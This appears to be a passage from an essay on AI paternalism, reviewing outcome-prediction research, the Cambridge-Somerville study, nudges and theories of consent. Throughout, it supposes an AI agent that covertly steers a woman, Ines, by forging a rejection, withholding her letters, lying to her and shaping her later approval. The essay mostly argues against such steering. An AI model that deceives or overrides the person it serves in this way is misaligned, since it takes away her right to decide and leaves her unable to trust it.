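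A Princeton group has gone further in turning records into prose. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) describes software that wrote more than 100 million life histories for four million people in the Netherlands, with several versions per person, each about three pages long. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues then trained a language model on such histories to predict births. It beat a simple demographic model, and improved when the histories included a conventional model's predictions. According to Ananthaswamy, it could not beat a good conventional model by itself. The group had to use a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, because the data could not leave a secure Dutch computing centre. They think larger models could do much better.

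Some of the best results in foreseeing harm come from medicine. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on the health records of about 400,000 people in Britain to estimate the risk of more than 1,000 diseases. The researchers compared pairs of people of the same sex and similar age, only one of whom went on to develop a given disease. Delphi-2M gave that person the higher risk 76 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 70 per cent for predictions ten years ahead, and 67 per cent on Danish records without retraining. For death as the next event, it was 97 per cent.

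Ranking people by risk is easier than predicting what will happen to any one of them. Shmatko and colleagues also used Delphi-2M to generate a possible medical future for each of some 63,000 people from the age of 60. In the first year, 17 per cent of the predicted diagnoses were correct, and twenty years later fewer than 14 per cent were. Guesses based only on age and sex were correct 12 to 13 per cent of the time. The model got the total amount of each disease about right, so it would be very useful for planning hospitals. Shmatko and colleagues say that chance strongly influences its predictions and that a range of futures is possible for any individual.

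*LifeLong Digital Twin* (2026) reports tests of four general-purpose OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, on predicting disease six months to ten years ahead. The researchers' system for using the models usually raised the models' scores by several points, which suggests that some of the error comes from how people use them.

### What a stronger agent might overcome

A far more capable agent could presumably remove most learning error, since it could find patterns that existing methods miss and might need fewer examples. It is unclear how much this would help with the records researchers already have. In the Dutch competition, very different methods ended up with similar scores, and combining them did not help. In the registers, adding more people beyond about 100,000 made little difference. The five best register models all missed the same 21 per cent of the people who had a child. A cleverer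 method might have found them, but it is at least as likely that nothing in the registers set them apart.

The agent would gain more from better information. Sivak and colleagues had no genetic data, health records from the registers or details of people's everyday social lives. When they combined the survey with the registers, the score on the people they could compare rose from 0.63 to 0.68. An agent that had watched Lola's street would have known about the neighbour, and one that had listened to Hennessey's family would not have needed a box for her to tick. Foresight good enough to justify steering a person might require years of close surveillance, which most people would object to even if the agent never acted on what it learned.

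A guardian could also keep watching and revise its predictions. The models in the American studies predicted from what was known at age nine and could not update, but a guardian could notice in the first week that Charles had moved to the basement. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions over very short periods, such as a day, to be an exception to the general rule that life outcomes are hard to predict. This makes late, small interventions easier to justify than early, large ones. An agent that waited until Ines was in the city and had begun to take a drug too often would know much more than one that had to decide before she left home, though by then she might be harder to help.

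Chance limits foresight in a different way. When Bella was nine, an agent could have foreseen her grades at fifteen only if it had foreseen her father's death. To predict whether a couple will conceive this month, it would need to know what is happening in individual cells. Sivak and colleagues point out that some of what they count as luck may have causes that better science could detect, such as genetic differences in fertility. But they expect much of it to remain unpredictable in practice because nobody will ever have the data. Whether any of it is truly random makes little difference to an agent that cannot make the measurements.

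A good deal of Ines's future depends on this sort of chance. Whether she meets her friend may depend on which flat is free the week she arrives, which may depend on whether a stranger's relationship lasts until spring. A very capable agent might estimate the probability of the addiction well and still be unable to predict whether she meets the friend.

None of these studies can show the limit of what such an agent could predict. The teams in the Dutch competition submitted their models in 2024, and AI has advanced a lot since then. When hundreds of researchers fail to predict something from a particular set of records, that is good evidence about those records and the methods of the time, but weak evidence about an agent with better methods and far more information. The results also don't give any reason to think that such an agent would have the near-certainty that Ines's case assumes, since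 nobody has come close to it in predicting any outcome of this kind over several years.

Even if these models scored better on these tests, they would still only predict what will happen if life goes on as usual, and an agent that wants to steer Ines has to know what would happen if it interfered. For people who already have a hospital record of some other illness, Delphi-2M predicts about eight times the usual rate of blood poisoning. This is partly because hospital records were missing for some people, and blood poisoning is diagnosed in hospitals. Keeping people out of hospital would not protect them from it. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating such patterns as causes that someone could act on to change a person's health.

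A model might likewise learn, correctly, that young people who move to Ines's city become addicted more often than those who stay at home. Living in the city may cause the addiction, or restless people may be more likely both to move there and to become addicted wherever they live. Both explanations fit the records and give the same forecast for Ines if she moves. But if the second is true and she is kept at home, she would lose the friend and the work and become addicted anyway.

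## What happens when helpers act on a mistaken model of someone's good?

Helpers who foresee a real danger can still choose the wrong remedy. In December 1799 George Washington's doctors correctly feared that he would die of a throat infection. They drained about five pints of his blood, and he died the same day.

To learn what bleeding did, the doctors would have had to compare patients they bled with similar patients they left alone. Nobody can make that comparison for a single person, but it works for groups if chance decides who is treated, because the groups will then be alike in most other ways. In the 1930s another doctor applied this method to the lives of several hundred boys.

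### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, who taught medicine and social ethics at Harvard, was appalled by a study of men from a Massachusetts reformatory, 80 per cent of whom had offended again. He thought a reliable adult friend from outside the family could steer a boy away from crime, and he called this "directed friendship". He founded a study to test the idea. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, describe that study as the first randomised experiment in criminology.

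Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police referred nearly 2,000 boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, near Boston. Some already played truant or stole, but Cabot's staff included a similar number whom teachers considered average, so that taking part would not mark a boy as a troublemaker. Psychologists rated the boys on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and the father's occupation, and matched 650 of them in pairs as closely as possible. With a few exceptions, a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor.

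The counsellors visited about twice a month for five and a half years on average. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, advised their parents and found doctors for those who needed one. Almost half the boys went to summer camp. The boys in the other group received none of this help. Wartime shortages led the staff to drop some pairs in 1942, which left 253 pairs, or 506 boys. The programme ended in 1945. The counsellors helped openly, and much of what they did was what a kind uncle might have done.

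Two early follow-ups, in 1948 and 1956, found no clear effect on crime. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) reports that the people who ran the programme expected the benefits to appear as the boys matured. In 1975 the criminologist Joan McCord, who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, began looking for the men, by then in their forties. She eventually found records for 98 per cent of them. When one man's family said he had died in a car crash in Canada, McCord wanted proof, and her assistant ended up interviewing him in a bar in Cambridge (Freakonomics Radio, *When Helping Hurts*).

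*Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) compared men who had received counselling with men who had not. Of the treated men, 42 per cent had been convicted of a serious crime, died before 35, or been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression, compared with 32 per cent of the others. If the counselling caused the difference, about 25 men had one of these outcomes because of it. Yet two-thirds of the treated men who answered McCord's questionnaire said the programme had helped them, and some said they would have gone to prison without their counsellors.

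| Follow-up and outcome | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 1948: had appeared in court, out of 325 | 96 | 92 |
| 1956: convicted of a serious crime, out of 253 | 107 | 95 |
| 1970s: at least two crimes, among men with a record | 78% | 67% |
| 1970s: white-collar or professional job, among men who replied | 29% | 43% |
| 1970s: any of the bad outcomes McCord counted | 42% | 32% |
| 2017: had died before 40, out of 253 | 18 | 14 |
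| 2017: median age at death | 69 | 70 |

McCord was so surprised that she redid the analysis from the beginning. Her son Geoffrey, then a volunteer mentor, stopped mentoring and told the boy he was too busy.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord later said on the radio that the treated men did worse on all seven of his mother's main measures. Gottfredson gives a more mixed account of her first report, in which equal numbers of men in each group had a conviction, equal numbers had died, and similar numbers had been treated for alcoholism. Among the men who died, those who had been treated died about six years younger. McCord also compared the groups on many outcomes, which makes it likelier that some differed by chance.

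The cuts of 1942 may also have biased the comparison. According to Gottfredson, the staff dropped treated boys who were doing well, along with their untreated partners, whose progress nobody had checked. That would leave the treated group slightly more troubled. The remaining untreated boys had a small advantage on 19 of 20 characteristics recorded before the programme.

McCord's first report, in 1978, also compared the two groups as wholes and kept men whose partner in the pair was missing. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane have described a reanalysis of the crime results that keeps the pairs intact. McCord had already used intact pairs in her 1981 analysis and still found harm.

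The latest follow-up covers deaths up to the end of 2017, by which time 446 of the 506 men had died. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how many had died, at what age or from what kind of cause. They conclude that the harm McCord saw in middle age did not persist. But their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a serious effect on early deaths, which would still be a harm even if the groups' death rates later evened out. Treated men were 15 per cent more likely to die before 40, but the data are consistent with anything from about half the risk to more than double.

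The harm is probable but not certain, and may have been smaller than the best-known figures suggest. Still, it is remarkable that no follow-up has found a clear benefit from five years of devoted attention.

The programme would probably have passed Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test, because most of the treated men who replied were glad of it. But they were comparing their lives with what they imagined would have happened without it. Only the untreated group could show what happened without the programme, and an agent that looks after Ines alone has no such group to compare her with.

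### Why might kindness have done harm?

McCord first suggested that the boys had come to depend on their counsellors and then lost them, that being helped had taught them to see themselves as needing help, or that the programme had raised hopes they could not fulfil. When she tested these ideas, she found some support only for the last, because treated men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages.

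Her son says her favourite theory was about values: the boys picked up the expectations of fairly privileged counsellors without getting the opportunities that those expectations suited. If she was right, the counsellors passed on an idea of a good life that had worked for them, and a benevolent agent might make the same kind of mistake with Ines.

Later McCord and the psychologist Thomas Dishion proposed another cause, *deviancy training*, in which boys encourage one another's bad behaviour by laughing or smiling at stories about it. Summer camp gave them plenty of time for this. Treated boys who went to camp once did no worse than their untreated partners, but those who went more than once did far worse, by a ratio the researchers put at ten to one. But counsellors decided who went, and may have sent the boys who were already in the most trouble.

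Gottfredson has since observed deviancy training in after-school programmes, mainly during unstructured activities, and found that having more adults around did not prevent it. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still reports support for deviancy training as an explanation of the harm. *Examining the Iatrogenic Effects of the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, which Welsh co-wrote, concluded that no single explanation covers all the harm.

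A programme can also succeed at one thing while failing at another, so judging it by a single outcome can mislead. In the early 1980s, schools in Charleston, South Carolina, gave extra counselling and tutoring to randomly chosen pupils who seemed at risk. Gottfredson found that 76 per cent of those in their final year graduated, compared with 42 per cent of similar pupils who had not been chosen. But the chosen pupils reported more involvement with drugs.

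### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Cabot's committee had little more than its own judgment to predict which boys would turn to crime. Wisconsin had a much better forecasting system. From 2012 to 2023, the state used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, and gave schools the estimate as a score from 0 to 100.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined nearly a decade of these scores and found that they ranked pupils accurately by risk. To see whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff for a higher-risk label, who were otherwise nearly identical. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

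One likely reason is that schools received a warning but no plan for helping the student. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. A teacher who learned that a twelve-year-old scored 61 still had to work out what the child needed.

In the version published in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could direct help just as well without individual scores, by looking only at pupils' schools and districts. They say this would be true even if the individual predictions were highly accurate and effective help existed, because Wisconsin is so segregated that pupils at the same school tend to face similar risks. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that forecasts for whole schools also make it clearer what the state should do. It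 can spend money on a struggling school, whereas a list of struggling children mostly repeats what teachers already know.

The labels may also have done harm. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, who had a difficult childhood and thinks her schools probably saw her as high risk. She credits the people who gave her a second chance, and says of children labelled this way that "you're not even giving them a chance". Wisconsin's education department (DPI) stopped providing the scores in October 2023.

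Other warning systems have done better. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that they can reduce chronic absence and the number of pupils who fail courses. Unlike Wisconsin's schools, the schools in that experiment also received a procedure for choosing help for each pupil and checking whether it worked.

A helper with limited resources also has to decide whether to improve its forecasts or help more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the two with a *prediction-access ratio*, the gain from reaching more people divided by the gain from predicting better. If a school has one counsellor for every two pupils in serious trouble, and each of those pupils needs a counsellor to themselves, even perfect forecasts will leave half of them without help.

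Knowing who is in most danger does not show who will benefit most from help. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) reports a trial in Johnson County in which outreach to people likely to return to jail worked best for the highest-risk group. The researchers could not have learned this from the risk scores alone. The paper notes that people at the highest risk might have needed more than the programme could offer.

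### A programme that worked

In the 1980s the psychologist Richard Tremblay and his colleagues tried to help disruptive kindergarten boys from poor parts of Montreal. Of about 250 boys, a randomly chosen minority received two years of coaching in social skills and self-control, and their parents were trained too. Pinker reports in *Early Lessons in Self-Control Bring Lifelong Benefits* that 69 per cent of the boys without coaching dropped out of high school and 32 per cent got a criminal record, compared with 55 and 21 per cent of the coached boys. As adults, the coached boys also earned about 20 per cent more.

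The coaching took place in small groups made up mostly of well-behaved classmates, so nobody was likely to win admiration by boasting about a theft. It also taught particular skills, whereas Cabot's counsellors offered friendship and whatever else seemed useful. The study does not prove that these differences explain the better results. The two programmes are closely connected, though. McCord worked with Tremblay, and Welsh and colleagues say the earlier study had a major influence on later trials of this kind. They also cite an early report on the Montreal boys as an example of short-term harm, so someone who judged both programmes within a year or two might have kept Cabot's and cancelled Tremblay's.

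### Do nudges work?

The agent could try something milder than years of counselling, such as a nudge. Automatic enrolment in pensions shows that nudges can have large effects, but researchers disagree about how well they work on average.

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group past about a sixth of its members. That average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Mertens's team calculated that severe *publication bias* could bring the figure down to 0.08. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies with methods that allow for this bias and got an average of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

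Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the bias from selective publication by obtaining the full records of two American organisations that design nudges for governments. Across 126 trials involving 23 million people, the nudges raised the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The researchers attributed about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication.

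An effect of 1.4 points can justify rewording a letter that a government was already going to send, but it would seldom save any particular person. Effects also vary widely around the averages. Maier's team accepts that some nudges may work well, but the agent would still need to know whether its own nudge was one of them.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the agent considers 20 ways to protect Ines from addiction, and none of them has any effect. Its estimates contain errors, so some plans look helpful and others harmful. The *standard error* is the typical size of these errors. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the best-looking plan will appear, on average, about 1.9 standard errors better than doing nothing.

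An agent that chooses the plan with the highest estimated benefit will tend to overestimate that benefit, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because overestimated plans are more likely to rank first. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It gets worse as the number of plans grows. Among 100 useless plans, the best looks about 2.5 standard errors better than doing nothing. Forty yes-or-no choices about a person's life produce about a trillion possible plans, and if all of them were useless, the best would look about seven standard errors better. A more powerful agent has more plans to choose from, so unless its estimates also improve, it will overestimate its chosen plan by more.

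The remedy is to move each estimate towards what such plans usually achieve, and to move it further when the evidence is weak. If plans of this kind do nothing on average, and the standard deviation of their true effects is half that of the errors in the estimates, the agent should expect only a fifth of any estimated benefit. This correction often favours a dull but widely tested plan over a brilliant untested one. To make it, the agent has to know how such plans usually turn out, which it can learn only if somebody has kept honest records of the failures.

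### When would the benefits exceed the costs?

A simple rule brings these uncertainties together. The agent should act only if

p × e × B > (1 − p) × c + k

Here *p* is the chance that the harm is coming, *e* is the chance that the intervention would prevent it, and *B* is the benefit of preventing it. Two terms count against intervening. *c* is the damage to someone the agent has wrongly flagged, and *k* is how wrong it is to act without consent.

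If the agent's forecasts are as good as those in the earlier example of a thousand people, *p* is about 0.55. Suppose *e* is 0.3, *B* is 10 and *c* is 4. The left side is then 0.55 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.65, and the right side is 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 before adding *k*. The agent should therefore leave Ines alone, even if acting without her consent is not wrong in itself. If *k* is zero, the result would reverse if *p* rose above about 0.57 or *e* above about 0.33. If *k* is 1, *p* would have to rise above about 0.71.

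An *e* of 0.3 is not pessimistic, since the Montreal coaching, one of the successes, reduced dropping out by about a fifth and criminal records by about a third. By the same measure, Cabot's programme had an *e* of about −0.3. When *e* is negative, no forecast can justify acting, and when it is close to zero, as it may have been in Wisconsin, better forecasts hardly help.

A warning can pass the test more easily. Even if it has only a one-in-ten chance of working, the left side is 0.55. If an unnecessary warning causes Ines half a point of worry, the right side is about 0.23, and *k* is small or zero because she can ignore the warning.

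The rule still makes intervention too easy to justify, because it counts *c* only for people who were never in danger. People whom the intervention fails to save also lose the job. If we include them, the right side becomes (1 − p × e) × c, which raises it from 1.8 to 3.34 in the example. We must also subtract from *B* anything the rescued person loses, such as a friend.

People who agree with Feinberg can't use the rule when Ines is making an informed choice. They will refuse to give *k* a number, since in his view her sovereignty is not something to weigh. Choosing numbers for *B* and *c* also requires assuming an answer to the dispute about what is good for her.

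### What a planner cannot easily know

The law and economics scholars Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman doubt that anyone could supply such numbers. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), they adapt Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. A paternalist needs to know what a person really wants, how strong her biases are, how those biases interact, and what she already does to control them. People also differ, so a policy that corrects one person's mistake may push another person into the opposite mistake.

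An agent that notices a person's weakness but overlooks her precautions against it will overcorrect. Ines, for example, may know that she is easily led, and so take little cash when she goes out and ask her sister to ring every Sunday. If the agent removes every temptation, she may drop these precautions because she no longer seems to need them. Biases can also offset one another. Someone who exaggerates both the pleasure and the danger of a drug may never touch it, and correcting only her fear could lead her to try it.

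Defenders of paternalism can reply that these problems matter most for fine adjustments, such as setting the right tax on sugar. Nobody needs a precise measure of Ines's biases to know that she would rather avoid ten years of addiction. An agent that watched her closely could also find out about the phone calls, which answers the part of the objection about hidden facts. Watching her helps less with preferences she has not formed yet, because there is nothing for the agent to find.

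James Lenman raises a wider doubt in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost any act can affect who meets whom and which children are born, and the effects spread for as long as there are people. Lenman argues that if an act is right only when its total consequences are best, we have hardly any idea which acts are right.

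Lenman thinks we have no good reason to believe that the unknown effects cancel out, and that ignorance does not entitle us to treat the possibilities as equally likely. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), thinks we can treat them as cancelling out in simple cases. Helping someone across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might leaving them on the kerb, and neither story is more plausible, so we can ignore both when we decide.

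Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Charities that save children's lives may also affect the size of the population, which could be good or bad in several ways. We have specific reasons on each side, and they do not mirror one another, so we cannot assume they cancel out. She calls this *complex cluelessness* and does not claim to have a full solution.

Which strangers Ines might sit beside on a train in either city is an uncertainty of the simple kind. Whether a sheltered life would make her more or less able to cope at 50 is closer to the complex kind, because there are real reasons to expect each outcome and no obvious way to weigh them. Only an agent with complete foresight would avoid both problems.

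The remote effects of leaving Ines alone are just as hard to foresee as those of intervening, so this uncertainty doesn't favour doing nothing. It does weaken any argument that a lie is justified because everything will turn out for the best. The more doubtful the distant benefits are, the more the decision depends on what the agent can see clearly, including the fact that it is lying to her.

### Small, reversible steps

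An agent that may be wrong about the danger, the remedy or the person has good reason to begin with something small that it can undo. This limits the damage and gives the agent time to learn. Suppose it lets Ines go to the city and waits to see whether she starts taking a drug too often. If she does, *p* might rise from 0.55 to 0.85. She may be harder to help by then, so suppose *e* falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The left side of the rule is now 0.85 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.7, and the right side is 0.15 × 4 + *k* = 0.6 + *k*. Intervening is easier to justify than it was before the wait, even though it is less likely to work.

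Waiting is a mistake when the first sign of the harm is the harm itself, as with a fatal overdose. A step may also be larger than it looks. Cabot's counsellors visited twice a month and could have stopped after any visit, but the visits went on for years. Watching the boys closely would not have revealed the problem, because both the boys and the counsellors were pleased with how things were going, and the harm appeared in records decades later.

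To learn from small steps, the agent needs a better test than satisfaction. An agent that looked after thousands of people could randomly choose who got a new kind of help first, compare them with those still waiting, and stop if the first group did worse. With only Ines to look after, it can only prefer steps whose mistakes it could correct. If it warns her about the city and later discovers that the city was never the cause, it can tell her so, but it can't undo a forged rejection, because the employer will have hired somebody else.

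## Can consent or disclosure make the intervention acceptable?

An agent that might be wrong about Ines could ask her permission. If she agreed, the agent's calculation would no longer include *k*, the wrong of acting without her consent, and the intervention would no longer be paternalism on Dworkin's definition. She could agree beforehand or approve afterwards. The agent might also argue, without asking her, that she would have agreed.

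### Tying oneself to the mast

Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. Psychiatry has a similar arrangement called a *self-binding directive*, or Ulysses contract. While well, a patient agrees to hospital admission and treatment that they expect to refuse in a later crisis. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). The patient signs the document with a member of the treatment team. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient cannot revoke it during the kind of crisis it covers.

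Many patients like the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, asked people in Britain whether a care plan should stand even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who responded, 77 per cent said definitely or probably yes. Among the 565 whose reasons the researchers studied, 82 per cent were in favour, and nearly nine in ten of those said that illness distorts their thinking. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment or lowering their risk of suicide. One person who had already given staff permission to detain them wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

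Support among patients in general may be lower than in this survey. The invitation went to about 20,000 people on a charity's mailing list, and fewer than 6 per cent of them completed a questionnaire. The question also began with the statement that some people think the idea is a good one. But many supporters knew what compulsion was like, since at least 36 per cent of them had been detained, compared with 25 per cent of those who rejected the idea.

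### When the later self objects

Some of the people who rejected self-binding thought their judgment during an episode was still valid. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", one wrote, claiming the right to make bad decisions. Another enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and did not want a psychiatrist to stop it. If these people are right about themselves, the directive and their wishes during an episode both reflect valid judgment, and there is no clear reason to favor the earlier one.

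Most patients who supported such directives would reply that a person in a severe episode cannot judge at all. They seemed to assume that doctors would override them only after they had clearly lost the ability to decide about treatment. In that case, the directive is the last decision the patient made about treatment while competent. Many of these patients also knew from past episodes what the illness did to them and how they felt about it afterwards.

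Ines has no such experience, and she would be of sound mind when she objected. Suppose that at 18 she had asked the agent to keep her away from anything that would cost her ten years of her life. At 22 she discovers it is withholding a letter and demands to see it. Her earlier request covers this case exactly, but competent adults are usually allowed to change their minds.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land in several years and means to give it to the peasants. He fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thought she might feel that she had made her promise to the young man, and that the older one could not release her from it. But the older man is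 just as sane as the younger one was. The wife can at least justify refusing him for the sake of the peasants, who would otherwise lose the land, whereas the agent could refuse only for the sake of Ines, who is herself asking for her letter.

At 27, while addicted, Ines would be closer to the psychiatric patients, although people with addictions can still make most decisions for themselves. Gamblers in Britain can bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years through a scheme called GAMSTOP, and they cannot cancel before the period ends. The scheme frustrates their later wishes, but they chose the restriction, they know it is there, and it is temporary. Ines could make a similar arrangement before she left for the city, such as asking the agent to tell her sister if she started taking drugs.

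### Agreeing to unnoticed steering

It is less clear whether Ines could agree to steering that she would not notice. Volunteers in a drug trial do agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, and some psychologists warn volunteers that an experiment will mislead them in some way. But these volunteers know roughly what the researchers will hide and for how long, and they can leave. An ethics committee has usually checked the plan too.

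Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, discuss a comparable problem with personal data. A person normally consents for a specific purpose, has a reasonable idea of what may follow, and can withdraw. An actor who records their voice for audiobooks cannot foresee everything that an AI system trained on the recordings might say in that voice, and cannot easily remove it from the system. If Ines told the agent, "Steer me however you think best," her consent would have similar faults. She could not foresee which jobs and friendships it would affect. She could cancel the arrangement, but might never see a reason to, because she would not notice what the agent was doing.

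A narrower agreement would be better. Ines might say that for the next five years the agent may rearrange her post and appointments to keep her off hard drugs, but may not lie to her. It must keep a record that her sister can read, stop if her sister objects, and show Ines everything at the end. Ines would not notice each act, but she would have agreed to acts of that kind, and someone she trusts could end them. However, for five years she might wonder whether the agent had delayed every letter that came late.

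The agent would have to ask for her consent early, because asking in the week the job offer was due would itself be a warning. The agent would also know which day and which wording would get her to agree. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, starts from the thought that consent is extremely important and often suspicious. Consent that the other party can predict perfectly is among the most suspicious kinds. The agent could reduce the suspicion by trying to help her understand the choice rather than to get a particular answer, as an honest adviser would.

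### Would she have agreed?

Doctors may give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion without her consent, and it seems natural to say that this is because she would have agreed. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) defends this reasoning against two objections.

One objection to relying on hypothetical consent, from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that it is no consent at all, rather than a weak kind. Consent is a power that has an effect only when someone uses it. Water that would have been there in other circumstances doesn't help someone who is thirsty. A second objection is that hypothetical consent is superfluous. If a patient would have agreed to treatment because she wants to live and has people she loves, those are already good reasons to treat her.

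Enoch considers the objection that hypothetical consent is superfluous. He replies that people could agree for quite different reasons, and that what matters morally may be what these cases share, which is that the person would agree. He answers the objection that hypothetical consent is not consent by asking why real consent matters in a given case, and whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. Real consent can protect a person's *sovereignty*, meaning that she has the final say. It can also protect what he calls *nonalienation*, which is roughly that her life fits her own deepest commitments. He thinks hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty.

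Enoch compares two more unconscious patients, both of whom would have refused the transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist with a religious objection, and the other is a man terrified of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the man, but he is unsure about the Christian Scientist, and is confident that treating her is at least more troubling. Her refusal is part of who she is, whereas the man may see his fear as a nuisance he wishes he could get rid of. Enoch also thinks hiding the transfusion from him afterwards would be much less bad than hiding it from her.

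This gives the agent some guidance. Ines presumably identifies with her wish to avoid addiction. Her wish to live in the city may be shallow, if she applied because a friend did, or deep, if she has wanted to leave home since she was twelve. She may also care deeply about running her own life, in which case even swapping two emails would go against that commitment while serving her wish to avoid addiction. The agent could see all this better than any doctor could.

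But the agent would only learn how well a plan fitted Ines's commitments. She also has the right to decide where she lives, and knowing what she would say does not entitle the agent to say it for her. In Enoch's version of Mill's bridge, the bystander and the man about to cross share no language, and an interpreter will take time to arrive. Ines is awake and speaks the agent's language, so an agent that imagines her answer instead of asking her seems to be avoiding her.

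If the agent has already asked Ines and she has refused, it might claim that she would have accepted if she were more rational. Enoch thinks an argument of this kind may justify treating a conscious patient whose only objection is a fear of needles. But he thinks imagined agreement could never be enough to override some refusals, such as a refusal of sex. A refusal to give up a job in another city falls between these cases, though it is usually closer to a considered decision than to a fear of needles.

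### Approval afterwards

Other philosophers have considered what the person says later. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents may restrict a child partly because the child will come to welcome the restriction. Rosemary Carter argued in 1977 that a person's later consent can justify paternalism, but she did not want to count consent that the intervention itself had produced.

Her exception matters because approval is evidence that an intervention was good only if the person would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose an intervention has an even chance of being good for Ines. If she would approve of a good one 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 30 per cent of the time, her approval raises the chance that it was good to 75 per cent:

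0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If the agent has shaped a person's tastes so that she would approve of the intervention 99 per cent of the time whether or not it was good for her, her approval is not evidence that it was. If the chance that it was good was 50 per cent before she approved, it is still 50 per cent afterwards.

Even informative approval comes too late to count as permission. If someone takes a neighbour's bicycle without asking and she later says she doesn't mind, she has dropped her complaint, but they still took it without permission. When the agent has produced Ines's approval, it has in effect made her decision to drop the complaint as well as its own decision to intervene.

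How glad a person is afterward may not show how wrong it was to intervene. Enoch imagines the Christian Scientist waking up perfectly content with her transfusion, and he still thinks treating her was more troubling than treating the man who fears needles.

Later approval deserves more weight when nobody has set out to produce it. Gergel and colleagues cite a few studies in which a substantial proportion of psychiatric patients later thought their compulsory treatment was justified. The patients were free to say that it wasn't, and many presumably did, so the approval of the others carries some weight.

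Ines cannot approve of something she has never heard about, so if the agent wants her real approval, it will have to tell her what it did. If it is going to tell her eventually, it needs a reason not to tell her now.

### People who would rather not know

One possible reason is that she might not want to hear it. In *Cassandra’s Regret* (2017), the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero report interviews with about a thousand adults in Germany, who answered ten questions about what they would want to know. These are seven of them:

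| Would you want to know... | No |
|---|---|
| what your partner will die of? | 90.4% |
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% |
| what you will die of? | 87.3% |
| on marrying, whether the marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% |
| whether there is life after death? | 56.9% |
| the sex of your child before birth? | 40.3% |

Only about 1 per cent wanted to know the answer to every question. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero suggest that people compare the worst regret each choice could bring and pick the choice with the smaller one. Suppose a woman would lose 50 points of happiness by learning that she will die young, and gain 20 by learning that she will live to be old. She could regret asking by 50 points but regret not asking by at most 20, so she doesn't ask. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero also predict that people become less willing to know as an event gets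 closer, which is another reason for the agent to raise the subject early.

Those offers were imaginary, but families with Huntington's disease face a real one. The disease is fatal and slowly destroys control of movement, thought and behaviour. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it, and a blood test can tell them with near certainty whether they have. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, estimate that only 17.4 per cent of British adults at this level of risk took the test between 1994 and 2014. Some of the others did not know they were at risk or could not easily get to a clinic, so not everyone who went untested chose not to know.

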